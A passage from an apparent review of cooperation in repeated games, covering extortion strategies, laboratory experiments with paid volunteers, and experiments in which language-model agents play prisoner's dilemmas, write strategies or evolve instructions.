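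Dyson would be right at any population size if players copied only opponents who had just beaten them. A generous player who scores 1.4 against an extortioner's 2.2 may then switch to extortion, but no extortioner has a reason to switch back, so the average score falls from 3 to 1. If players follow Schlag's imitation rule instead, the generous strategy takes over.

Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who helped found the evolutionary game theory of reciprocity, also replied. They welcomed the discovery and called their one objection semantic. Evolution, whether biological or cultural, happens to a population, so in their view Press and Dyson's evolutionary players "don't evolve but adapt". In a population, more and more players will act like a successful one, "be they your offspring or your epigones" (imitators). A successful extortioner will therefore meet more extortioners, and they will get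 nothing from one another.

The objection is semantic only in that it doesn't dispute the theorem. Press and Dyson had warned, in a parenthesis, that true Darwinian evolution in a population might not fit their loose definition. But many readers would take "dominates any evolutionary opponent" to mean that evolution favours the strategy, and in large single populations it doesn't.

Sigmund and Nowak were also right that imitation can take the place of reproduction. In the single-population simulations by Hilbe and colleagues and by Stewart and Plotkin, strategies spread by imitation. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, likewise attribute the instability of extortion to players who adopt better-performing strategies.

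None of this gives a player a reason not to extort a single opponent who learns selfishly. In the exchange, Press took up the separate question of what she should do if the opponent also understands these strategies.

Press suggested a treaty in which each player uses a strategy that fixes the other's score at 3. If one player's score drops, the treaty allows her to lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither can raise her own score by cheating, because the other player controls it. Press hoped that this would leave room for deliberation and negotiation, whereas tit for tat retaliates at once.

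The treaty depends on two players who watch their scores and respond. Suppose instead that a population adopted a fixed strategy of this kind, such as (1, 0.99, 0.015, 0.01), which gives every opponent an average of 3. A lone constant defector would also get 3, so it would tie with the residents at first. But against a defector, another defector gets 1, while a resident gets only 0.5. Once a second defector appeared, defection would have the advantage, and under the replicator equation it would take over.

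## Experiments with people who play for money

In the tournaments and simulations, strategies spread because a program copied them. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers who score more points earn more money, but they don't reproduce more as a result. If the thresholds from the evolutionary models still predict how the volunteers play, reproduction can't be the reason.

### Six versions of the game

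Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University. In each round, a lone defector got 50 points and a lone cooperator 12, while two defectors got 25 each. Two cooperators got 32, 40 or 48 points each, and the probability that a match continued for another round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six versions of the game. Each student played only one version, in a session with 11 to 19 others. After every match the computer randomly paired the students again, and they played between 23 and 77 matches in a little under an hour. A point was worth 0.6 cents, and the average student earned about $26.

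The calculation that gave 1/17 for the standard points works here too. If a match lasts n rounds on average and mutual cooperation pays R, tit for tat does better than constant defection when its share is above

13 / (n(R − 25) − 12)

The table compares this threshold with the percentage of students who cooperated in the first round of a match.

| Expected rounds | Points for mutual cooperation | Share of tit for tat needed | Cooperated, first match | Cooperated, all matches |
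|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | no share is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in every version except the first. In that version students learned to defect, and late in the sessions only about 5 per cent opened with cooperation, much as in one-shot games. But cooperation also declined in the two versions where the threshold is above one-half. In the three where the threshold is lower, cooperation rose on average from 47 per cent in the earliest matches to 71 per cent in late ones.

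If we treat the cooperation rate in the first match as the starting share of tit for tat, comparing that share with the threshold predicts the direction of change in five of the six versions. This is a rough test, because a student who cooperates in round one may not be playing tit for tat.

In the exception, cooperation fell even though 57 per cent cooperated at first and only 38 per cent were needed for tit for tat to be ahead. The incentive was weak, since at that starting share tit for tat was ahead by only about 6 points (less than four cents) a match. In simulations that Dal Bó and Fréchette based on the students' behaviour, cooperation in this version was still at around 40 per cent after 1,000 matches. Under the replicator equation, a population would move away from a point so close to the threshold, but people who choose somewhat at random when two options pay about the same can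 stay there.

### Equilibrium is not enough

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, published in a journal in 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, and about 157,000 choices. By the seventh match, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it couldn't.

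The threshold separates high cooperation from low more sharply. Economists call cooperation risk dominant if the threshold is below one-half, which means that cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks her opponent is equally likely to cooperate conditionally or to defect throughout. By the fifteenth match, 63 per cent cooperated in round one where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 per cent where it wasn't.

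Most people may not cooperate even when cooperation is risk dominant. Below one-half, cooperation becomes more common as the threshold falls, but the rate is high only when the threshold is very low. The survey contrasts two versions of the game in which cooperation could be an equilibrium. Nearly everybody cooperated in the version with a threshold of about 5 per cent by the survey's formula, and hardly anybody did in the version with a threshold of about 80 per cent.

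How much a player loses by being exploited explains much of this difference. With the standard points, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The lone cooperator's score of 0 doesn't appear in this condition, because two players who are sure of each other never receive that score. Yet people cooperate less when the lone cooperator loses more, so they are evidently not sure of each other.

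The survey's two authors helped write papers that supplied 73 per cent of its subjects, but they report that the main results hold without those papers. A harder problem is that a rival index, which measures how far the continuation probability exceeds the minimum for risk dominance, predicts cooperation about as well as the threshold does. The two were so closely correlated in past experiments (about −0.92) that the data can't separate their effects. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, who cite the survey, still say it is unclear exactly what determines cooperation.

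The results count against some of the theorems as predictions about people. Theories that select defection however patient the players are, as some models with costly complexity do, can't explain 85 per cent cooperation. A theory that selects cooperation whenever it is an equilibrium can't explain 19 per cent. The low figure doesn't count against Fudenberg and Maskin's evolutionary argument for cooperation, because that argument assumes an endless game and these students expected two or four rounds.

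### What people learn from earlier matches

People have to play several matches before the theory describes them well. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had subjects play a single match at each of three continuation probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette used later experiments to estimate how people would respond to the same increase with the same payoffs. They estimated that cooperation would rise from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

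These figures better fit Mailath's view that correct expectations come mainly from experience. If people worked out the equilibrium before playing, the first match should look much like the fifteenth.

In the pooled data, a person whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation herself, although her next partner is probably somebody else. She is also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a match of 15 rounds than after one of 5. The effect of match length is odd, because most people gave exactly the right answer when one experimenter asked them how long a match would last on average. Perhaps those who got it wrong were still learning, or perhaps a long match gives people a better idea of what cooperation can earn.

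Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student in their experiment. In the model, a student estimates how many of the others play tit for tat rather than constant defection, and revises the estimate after seeing each partner's first move. She then usually picks the strategy with the higher expected score, and her choices become less random with practice. Cooperation rates in simulated groups of 14 such students differed from those in the real groups by only about 5 percentage points on average.

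The fit is less impressive because the researchers tested the model on the same choices they had used to estimate it. About a fifth of the students also always made the same first move, and the simulations had them keep making it. Still, the model assumes only that players want points and remember past partners.

Many students switched from defection to cooperation when matches had four expected rounds and mutual cooperation earned 48 points. Copying partners who had outscored them cannot explain this, because a constant defector never scores less than her partner. Students could have switched by imitating successful people in other pairs, but they would first have had to find out how those people had scored.

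### Which strategies people use

An experimenter observes moves, but a strategy also specifies what to do in situations that never arise. If two people cooperate throughout a match, each might be playing tit for tat, unconditional cooperation, or grim trigger, which defects forever once the other player defects. The repeated game has no ESS for the same reason: different strategies can produce identical moves.

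To get round this problem, researchers can list some candidate strategies, allow for occasional mistakes, and estimate which mixture makes the observed moves most likely. They can also ask people for a complete plan. The survey covers 17 experimental treatments, each studied by one of these methods. In 15 of them, constant defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most people. Unconditional cooperation was usually rare, and Pavlov, which does well in simulations, was never common. *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), a working paper on an elicitation study by the same two economists, also found that Pavlov was not prevalent. A later version appeared in 2019.

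The plans people gave in this study changed with the threshold. When mutual cooperation paid 32 points and the continuation probability was 3/4, the threshold was 81 per cent, and 47 per cent of people chose constant defection. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the threshold was 22 per cent. The share choosing constant defection fell to 14 per cent, and the share choosing tit for tat rose from 10 to 39 per cent.

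The two methods give closer estimates of how many people cooperate than of how they punish defection. With 48 points for mutual cooperation and a continuation probability of 3/4, estimates from moves gave 55 per cent tit for tat and 2 per cent grim trigger. When a different group of people gave their plans for the same game, 30 per cent chose tit for tat and 35 per cent grim trigger. Nearly everybody cooperates in this game, so their moves rarely show how they would respond to a defection.

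Estimates also depend on which strategies the researcher tests for. From the same data, one team concluded that 55 per cent of people played tit for tat, while the economist Yves Breitmoser concluded that 90 per cent played a randomising strategy he called semi-grim. Semi-grim cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. If only one player defected, it cooperates with the same intermediate probability whichever player that was.

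Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by letting people randomise openly. Each of 124 people who had passed a quiz on the instructions set a probability of cooperating, from 0 to 100 per cent, for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which allows more than ten billion strategies. About 30 per cent of people nevertheless chose exactly tit for tat, grim trigger or constant defection, and another 25 per cent chose something close to one of these. Most of the strategies involved some randomising, but people moved towards the three simple ones as they gained experience.

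Nobody built semi-grim, but it came out as one of the most popular strategies when Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's set of candidate strategies to the moves in their own experiment. People who randomised tended to be more likely to cooperate after a round in which only they had defected than after one in which only their partner had, as in tit for tat.

Strategies that look back only one round may not fully describe how people play long matches. In an earlier study of such matches, Romero and Rosokha (2017) found the same three basic strategies, but also longer-memory features that caused cooperation to decline within a match.

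### When people know the last round

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the payoffs and the number of rounds have a significant effect on initial cooperation. Backward induction predicts no such effect, because it implies defection from the first round in any prisoner's dilemma of known length. Someone who is unsure about her opponent would respond to the payoffs and the number of rounds, because in a ten-round game with the standard points she again needs only a 1 in 17 chance of meeting tit for tat to make cooperating at the start worthwhile.

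For more than half a century, researchers had not settled whether experience teaches people to defect. Embrey and colleagues found that behaviour does move towards backward induction. People come to cooperate until a certain round, and the first defection comes earlier as they play more matches. In the last round, cooperation always falls close to zero.

The ten-round totals given earlier may explain why this takes time. Against an opponent who cooperates to the end, stopping cooperation after nine rounds earns 2 points more than stopping after eight. Against an opponent who stops after nine, it earns 2 points less. A player should therefore stop after eight only if she thinks that at least half of the others stop after nine. If people learn from their partners, they will take each step of the unravelling only after about half of them have taken the previous step. Players with common knowledge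 of rationality would reason through all the steps before round one.

Players who don't know which round is last can't reason backward from it. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of known length that lasted as long on average, and found that people cooperated more when the end was random. But in a later experiment on contributions to a public good, a random ending didn't raise contributions, though it did reduce the drop between the first round and the last.

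In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens, people could choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. They cooperated more if the game might continue. Few cooperated in a last round, even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Most of the cooperation was therefore meant to earn points in later rounds, which requires players to care about those points but not about descendants.

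### Refusing to be extorted

A player who wants only points should give in to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. In the 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, which McAvoy and colleagues later reanalysed, many students didn't. By the end, they were cooperating with the strongly extortionate program only about a third of the time.

Suppose a student playing against Press and Dyson's extortioner cooperates at random in one-third of rounds. Over a long match she averages 1.36 points a round, compared with 1.91 if she always cooperates, so at ten cents a point she gives up about five cents a round. The extortioner's average falls from 3.73 to 2.08, a loss three times as large as hers. Someone who dislikes unequal scores can therefore narrow the gap from 1.82 points to 0.72 at that cost.

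In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak attribute the students' resistance to a concern for fairness, but students who thought they were playing a person and wanted to pressure that person would have resisted too. The experiment is limited as a study of selection because the programs never changed, so the generous program's higher average score did not make it more common.

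People may be more willing to profit from extortion if somebody else carries it out. Hilbe and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on climate negotiations, which suggests that people who don't use extortion themselves may vote for representatives who do.

Paying people to outscore others would change what points are worth to them, much as a population of two changes what points are worth to a strategy. Roth and Murnighan came close to this in 1978, when they gave a prize to the best player instead of paying for each point. At the highest continuation probability, 36 per cent of their subjects cooperated in the first round, compared with an estimated 62 per cent of beginners in later experiments that paid by the point. The prize may explain part of the gap, but so may the fact that their subjects played against a program. A more recent experiment found that people cooperate less when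 they focus on their partner's payoff.

### Money, utility and the choice of partners

Experimenters know how much money a point is worth, but not how much utility it gives a player. In the version with four expected rounds and 40 points for mutual cooperation, the threshold is 27 per cent. If a student minds being exploited in the first round as much as losing another 13 points, her threshold is 26/61, or about 43 per cent. If she believes the share is 35 per cent and defects, we can't tell from her move whether she has miscalculated or wants something besides money.

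Several results suggest that money is nevertheless a fair substitute for utility in these games. In one study in the survey, most people said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. How much they gave away in a separate task, where one person divides a sum of money, predicted cooperation only in games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Generosity seems to matter most where the hope of future points gives people no reason to cooperate.

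Attitudes to risk had no consistent effect either. In the pooled data, multiplying every payoff by a constant or adding a constant to every payoff made no significant difference. Expected utility theory implies this if utility rises linearly with money, whereas the scale of the points would matter in a small population under selection. The finding may not hold for stakes much larger than a few cents a round.

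Experimenters also decide who meets whom. They usually pair people at random and draw new pairs after each match, as the replicator equation assumes. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found no difference between three ways of assigning new partners, but none of the three let cooperators seek each other out. Random pairing also makes it hard to separate the two readings of the threshold. A student forms her belief about how many others cooperate by meeting a random sample of the people in her session, so with experience it comes to resemble the actual share of cooperators.

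In another experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen person could replace one of her partners every ten rounds with somebody who was sitting out and earning nothing. Even without a program to fix the terms, the people in this position learned to use their power to get their partners to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

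## Experiments with AI agents in repeated games

Experimenters can pay volunteers for points, but they can't decide what the volunteers want. They can at least write down a goal for an AI agent. Most recent experiments use large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions, called a prompt. In the prompt, the experimenter may tell a model to get as many points as it can or to be selfish, or may not mention points at all. The experimenter also decides whether points have no effect, make a strategy more common, or change how an agent plays.

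Researchers often call these experiments evolutionary, although in most of them the models never change. To interpret a result, we need to know what goal the agents had, how their scores affected them, whether they played against copies of themselves, and whether selection changed the agents themselves or only their numbers.

### Models that multiply without changing

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven round-robin tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard points. Language models made almost 32,000 decisions across the tournaments. In six of them, one model from OpenAI and one from Google's Gemini series played alongside ten hand-written strategies, such as tit for tat, grim trigger and Pavlov. Before each move, a model received the rules, the moves so far, the chance that the match would end after the round,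 and an instruction to maximise its total score. It wrote out its reasons before choosing.

These tournaments had five phases and began with two copies of each type of agent. In each phase, every agent played every other agent, including copies of its own type. To set each type's number of copies for the next phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided its average score per move by the average across types, squared the result, multiplied it by the type's current number of copies, and rounded to whole agents. Scores affected only the number of copies. A Gemini agent in the last phase was the same model with the same instructions as in the first, and it had no memory of earlier matches.

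The older models in the table are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Models and chance of ending | Gemini copies at end | OpenAI copies at end | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 2 | 2 | 63% | 81% |
| Older, 25% | 2 | 2 | 47% | 80% |
| Newer, 10% | 2 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| Newer, 25% | 2 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
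| Newer, 75% | 16 | 0 | 2% | 96% |
| Newer, 10%, random player re-added each phase | 3 | 2 | 84% | 87% |

When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Against tit for tat, defecting throughout earns an average of 5.33 points and cooperating earns 4, so a player who wants points should defect. Gemini nearly always did. OpenAI's model had the same instructions but cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves, and it was extinct by the third phase. From the fourth phase on, only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat were left. They defected against each other and against their own kind, so every player earned about 1 point a round.

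Over the whole tournament the two models had nearly the same average score per move, 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for OpenAI's model. But OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when cooperators remained, while Gemini's average includes the later phases of mutual defection. The number of copies of each type depended on its score relative to the others in the same phase.

A written goal is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do. Payne and Alloui-Cros compared the models' stated reasons and found that Gemini referred to the length of the match more often and more explicitly. In one of the few cases where it cooperated in the 75 per cent tournament, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds. They take such errors as a sign that the written reasoning determines the move. That is plausible, but a few examples can't rule out that a model sometimes writes reasons to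 suit a move it would have made anyway.

In the 25 per cent tournament with the newer models, the number of copies of each type never changed, and Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this chance of ending is a "sweet spot" for stability. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Under their rule, a type with two copies gains a third only if its score is at least 12 per cent above the average, and loses one only if its score is more than 13 per cent below. Under the replicator equation, smaller differences in score would have changed the shares. They also ran each tournament only once, so a model finishing with three copies instead of two means little, though a result of 16 to 0 is much harder to attribute to luck.

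In the 10 per cent tournament with the newer models, the most successful player was a hand-written program that estimates its opponent's strategy from the moves so far and plays the best reply. Selection increased it from two copies to seven, even though its calculations use only points and take no account of reproduction.

The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped most of the hand-written strategies. After a round in which only the opponent had defected, Claude cooperated 63 per cent of the time, OpenAI's model 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Each model started with four copies. Claude finished with five, OpenAI's model with three and Gemini with six.

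### Strategies written before the match

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to do this, using a protocol that Richard Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer code. Each did this under three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation, and one that had the model criticise and revise its own strategy.

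The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard points. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents with the Moran process. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that kind for every match, and high-scoring attitudes spread until all 12 agents had the same one. The models had already written the strategies, and selection changed only how many agents had each attitude. All the agents in a population used strategies written by the same model, so the results don't show which company's model would win if they met.

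When the population started with four agents of each attitude, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The aggressive attitude won between 2 and 27 per cent of the 500 runs for each combination, compared with the third it would have won if scores had made no difference. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by mistake, the aggressive attitude won between 14 and 40 per cent.

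Zúñiga Bolívar calls this a cooperative bias that the new models share with earlier ones. Much of it is explained by the length of the matches, regardless of who writes the strategies. With 1,000 rounds, tit for tat outscores constant defection once it makes up about 1/2,000 of the population, and the cooperative agents started with a third. The scores for GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt fit this pattern.

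| Average per round | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 |

The cooperative strategies score higher in both columns. A model would produce this table just by writing cooperative strategies that retaliate and aggressive strategies that provoke retaliation.

Models still differed widely under the same rules. In runs where eight of the 12 starting agents were aggressive, the aggressive attitude won 12 per cent of the time with the strategies Claude wrote from the plain prompt, and 65 per cent with those Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the disguised prompt. Part of that gap comes from the prompts. Zúñiga Bolívar also warns that differences between companies may reflect how well their models write code, since each model coded its own strategies.

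Strategies labelled "aggressive" can also cooperate a good deal with each other. After Claude had criticised and revised its strategies, the aggressive attitude won 23 per cent of the balanced runs, up from 2 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that prompts meant to improve strategies may make aggressive populations more likely. But Claude's revised aggressive strategies average 2.43 against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so a population made up of them is closer to full cooperation than to full defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies from the disguised prompt are more worrying, because they average only 1.29 against each other and won 24 per cent of the balanced runs.

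### Larger groups

Withholding cooperation punishes only the defector in a two-player match, but it punishes everybody in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used three 20-round games for groups of 4 or 64 players. In one, the public goods game, a player can keep a point or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. After each round, players learn only how many others contributed.

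Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each game. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom had chosen a model and an attitude. After playing, a user looked at a random peer and sometimes switched to that peer's model and attitude. The switch was slightly more likely if the peer had scored more. A lead of a tenth of the possible range raised its probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The users imitated rather than reproduced, and the models stayed fixed throughout. A user who switched drew a new strategy of the same kind as the peer's instead of copying it.

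The table shows groups' total scores after about 2,000 generations, on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users had chosen the selfish attitude. Willis and colleagues conclude that imitating successful users could start a race to the bottom where many assistants interact.

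In the public goods game, though, the larger group faces a harder dilemma even before any imitation. A player who contributes a point gets half of it back in a group of 4 and 1/32 of it back in a group of 64, so the player loses 0.5 points in the smaller group and about 0.97 in the larger one.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helps cooperation in small groups, because some of these groups will by chance consist entirely of collective players and score very well. But the groups form at random, so collective and selfish users have practically the same chance of being grouped with collective partners. The collective attitude can score more on average only if adding one cooperator makes the rest of the group cooperate more. This is much easier in a group of 4, where each player accounts for a third of the behaviour the others see. A user who wanted points and understood this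 would choose the collective attitude in such a group without copying anyone.

### Agents that inherit instructions

In a few experiments, selection does change how the agents behave, because text passes from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each. In every round, each donor could give up some of its units, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so they could not retaliate directly, but donors saw how their recipient had treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This went on for ten generations, with no change to the model itself.

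The prompt gave each agent the goal of ending with as many units as possible and included a rule that the best-performing half would survive. These aims differ because when an agent gives away 1 unit, the recipient gains 2. An agent that wants units can ignore the recipient's gain. For an agent that wants to survive, only rank matters, and the gift makes it lose 3 units relative to the recipient. Twelve agents were competing for six places, which is the kind of situation in which Schaffer found that spite can be advantageous.

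Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Over time, Claude's strategies included increasingly elaborate ways to reward generous agents and punish free riders, while GPT-4o's became less trusting. Results also varied a lot between runs with the same model. All three models received the same prompt, so it can't explain why their societies developed so differently. We also don't know which of the two aims any of them was pursuing.

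We also can't be sure that selection caused the changes. A model that keeps rewriting strategies may make them gradually more generous, or more suspicious, regardless of the scores. Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group in which survival was random.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a reproduction step in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, though their agents did arithmetic and didn't play a repeated game. Each run had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their instructions. The agents never learned how the market paid them, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right. When one went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

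One market paid 100 for every answer and charged 500 for a wrong one. At first only 37 per cent of answers were right, so the average agent lost about 215 a round. After 25 rounds 94 per cent were right, and the average agent gained about 70. Another market paid 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. Answers shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and the share that were right fell from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. Claude needs to write out its working to do long multiplication, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones.

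In the comparison group, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This change was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone tends to produce more careful instructions, so selection may explain only part of the rise to 94 per cent. Selection clearly explains the fall to 10 per cent, since accuracy moved in the opposite direction when agents were removed at random.

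No agent in this market had any reason to want a high balance, but after 25 rounds the population behaved as if it wanted one, because the experimenters used balances to decide whose instructions to copy. Almost the reverse happened in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where the models were told to pursue points but the points never changed how they played.

### Raising the stakes

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number can change selection in a finite population, but it doesn't change a rational player's choice. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such scaling. The models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties, and the prompt told them the number of rounds. Two cooperators received a penalty of 2 each, and two defectors received 6 each. If only one player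 defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000.

Five models played 10,000 games in five languages. The prompt instructed the agents to minimise their total penalty, although the Arabic and Chinese versions inconsistently instructed them to maximise a reward. It also described each agent as cooperative or selfish. Both agents in each game used the same model. The agents saw the penalties in the game history, but the penalties did not make any strategy or model more common.

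The scale made a difference to all five models.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as they grew.

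Han and colleagues also calculated what would happen to a population of 100 players who choose among four simple strategies and imitate each other, using the same kind of copying rule as Willis and colleagues. If a peer's result is better by 2 before rescaling, a player copies it with probability 50.05 per cent at a scale of 0.01, 55 per cent at a scale of 1, and almost 100 per cent at a scale of 100. Larger stakes therefore make selection more reliable. In a ten-round game, selection favours constant defection, which took over almost completely at the largest scales. When the results of the experiment are pooled across the five models, however, play that resembled constant defection became less common as the stakes rose.

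This is not evidence against the evolutionary model. Han and colleagues warn that they are comparing "two different objects", selection among rules and the behaviour of fixed agents. Larger stakes speed up copying in the calculation, which could not happen in the experiment because the agents did not copy each other. The pooled trend also comes mainly from GPT and Grok.

The models don't fit the theory of rational choice either, at least if their utility is the penalty in the prompt. Other parts of the prompt may also affect their choices, such as the story about a criminal interrogation and the line about their character, and these don't scale with the penalties. Strangely, Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. The story may partly explain this, since a cooperative suspect in an interrogation could be one who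 helps the police. Small decimals may also have affected the models' behaviour, since most of the changes happened at or below the original scale.

All five models also tended to repeat their own last move more than they responded to their partner's. Tit for tat does well in evolutionary models because it punishes a partner's defection, and a player who mostly repeats her own moves does not do this. An overall cooperation rate can hide this lack of response. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which compares models with people in repeated dilemmas on networks, likewise reports that the agents' behaviour differs between the group level and the individual level.

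### Learners that shape other learners

In reinforcement learning, a score changes how the agent itself plays. Two programs that each learn selfishly with a fixed partner often end up defecting, and opponent shaping is a way to avoid this. An ordinary learner works out how a change in its strategy would affect its score if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A shaper also considers how the change would affect what its partner learns next.

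Suppose that two programs play a long match with the standard points. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The shaper defects after a defection and cooperates with probability r after cooperation, so it cooperates in a fraction ry of the rounds. The average scores are

Shaper: 1 + 4y − ry − ry²

Partner: 1 + 4ry − y − ry²

Let r and y both start at 0.5. If the shaper raises r to 0.6, its score immediately falls from 2.625 to 2.55. An ordinary learner would therefore keep lowering r until it always defected.

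But r also affects how much the partner gains by cooperating. The partner's score rises with y at a rate of

4r − 1 − 2ry

which is 0.5 when r is 0.5 and 0.8 when r is 0.6. Suppose that the partner learns by raising y by 0.2 times this rate. Its probability of cooperating then goes up to 0.6 if the shaper left r alone, and to 0.66 if the shaper raised it. The shaper averages 2.92 in the first case and 2.98 in the second, so a single learning step by the partner is enough to make the early loss worthwhile.

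In general, a shaper adds a second term to the ordinary estimate of how its score depends on its strategy. This term is the product of the partner's learning rate, the effect of the partner's strategy on the shaper's score, and the effect of the shaper's strategy on what the partner gains by adjusting. It is zero if the partner doesn't learn. Shaping doesn't require a population or copies of any player. A shaper that maximizes only its own score may do better by extorting its partner than by sharing the gains, as Press and Dyson's extortioner does.

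The shaper needs to know or estimate how its partner learns in order to calculate the extra term. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) instead have a program learn to enforce a relation between the two players' scores. They extend zero-determinant strategies to games whose payoffs depend on a changing environment.

Tit for tat is the simplest example of such a strategy in an unchanging game. With the standard points, its score in a round minus its partner's is

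5 × (partner's cooperation − its own cooperation)

where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. Since tit for tat's next move is a copy of its partner's current one, this equals five times the difference between its own next move and its own current move. When we add up the rounds, everything cancels except the first move and the one after the last. Tit for tat can therefore never fall more than 5 points behind, however long the match, and the average scores in an endless match are equal.

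A changing environment makes this harder. In one of the examples that McAvoy and colleagues describe, a blue player and a red player find a coin that is alternately blue and red. Picking up a coin earns a player b. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses c. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour, and if both reach for a coin, chance decides who gets it. When b and c are both 4, the average scores are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

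| Player's average | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Two cooperators score 4 and 0 in any single round, depending on the colour of the coin. A strategy that enforces equal scores must therefore take the coins into account and balance the scores over time. McAvoy and colleagues give an algorithm with which a program can find such strategies, or close approximations, through experience alone, without any agreement with its partner.

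Only the partner of the program that enforces equality is trying to maximise its own points. Since their scores are equal in the long run, the partner can raise its own score only by raising both. McAvoy and colleagues illustrate the effect with a selfish learner facing a fixed opponent in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Against most fixed strategies, the learner ends up defecting. It eventually learns to cooperate with Pavlov, but this can take a long time, and Pavlov can lose points in the meantime. It learns to cooperate with tit for tat quickly.

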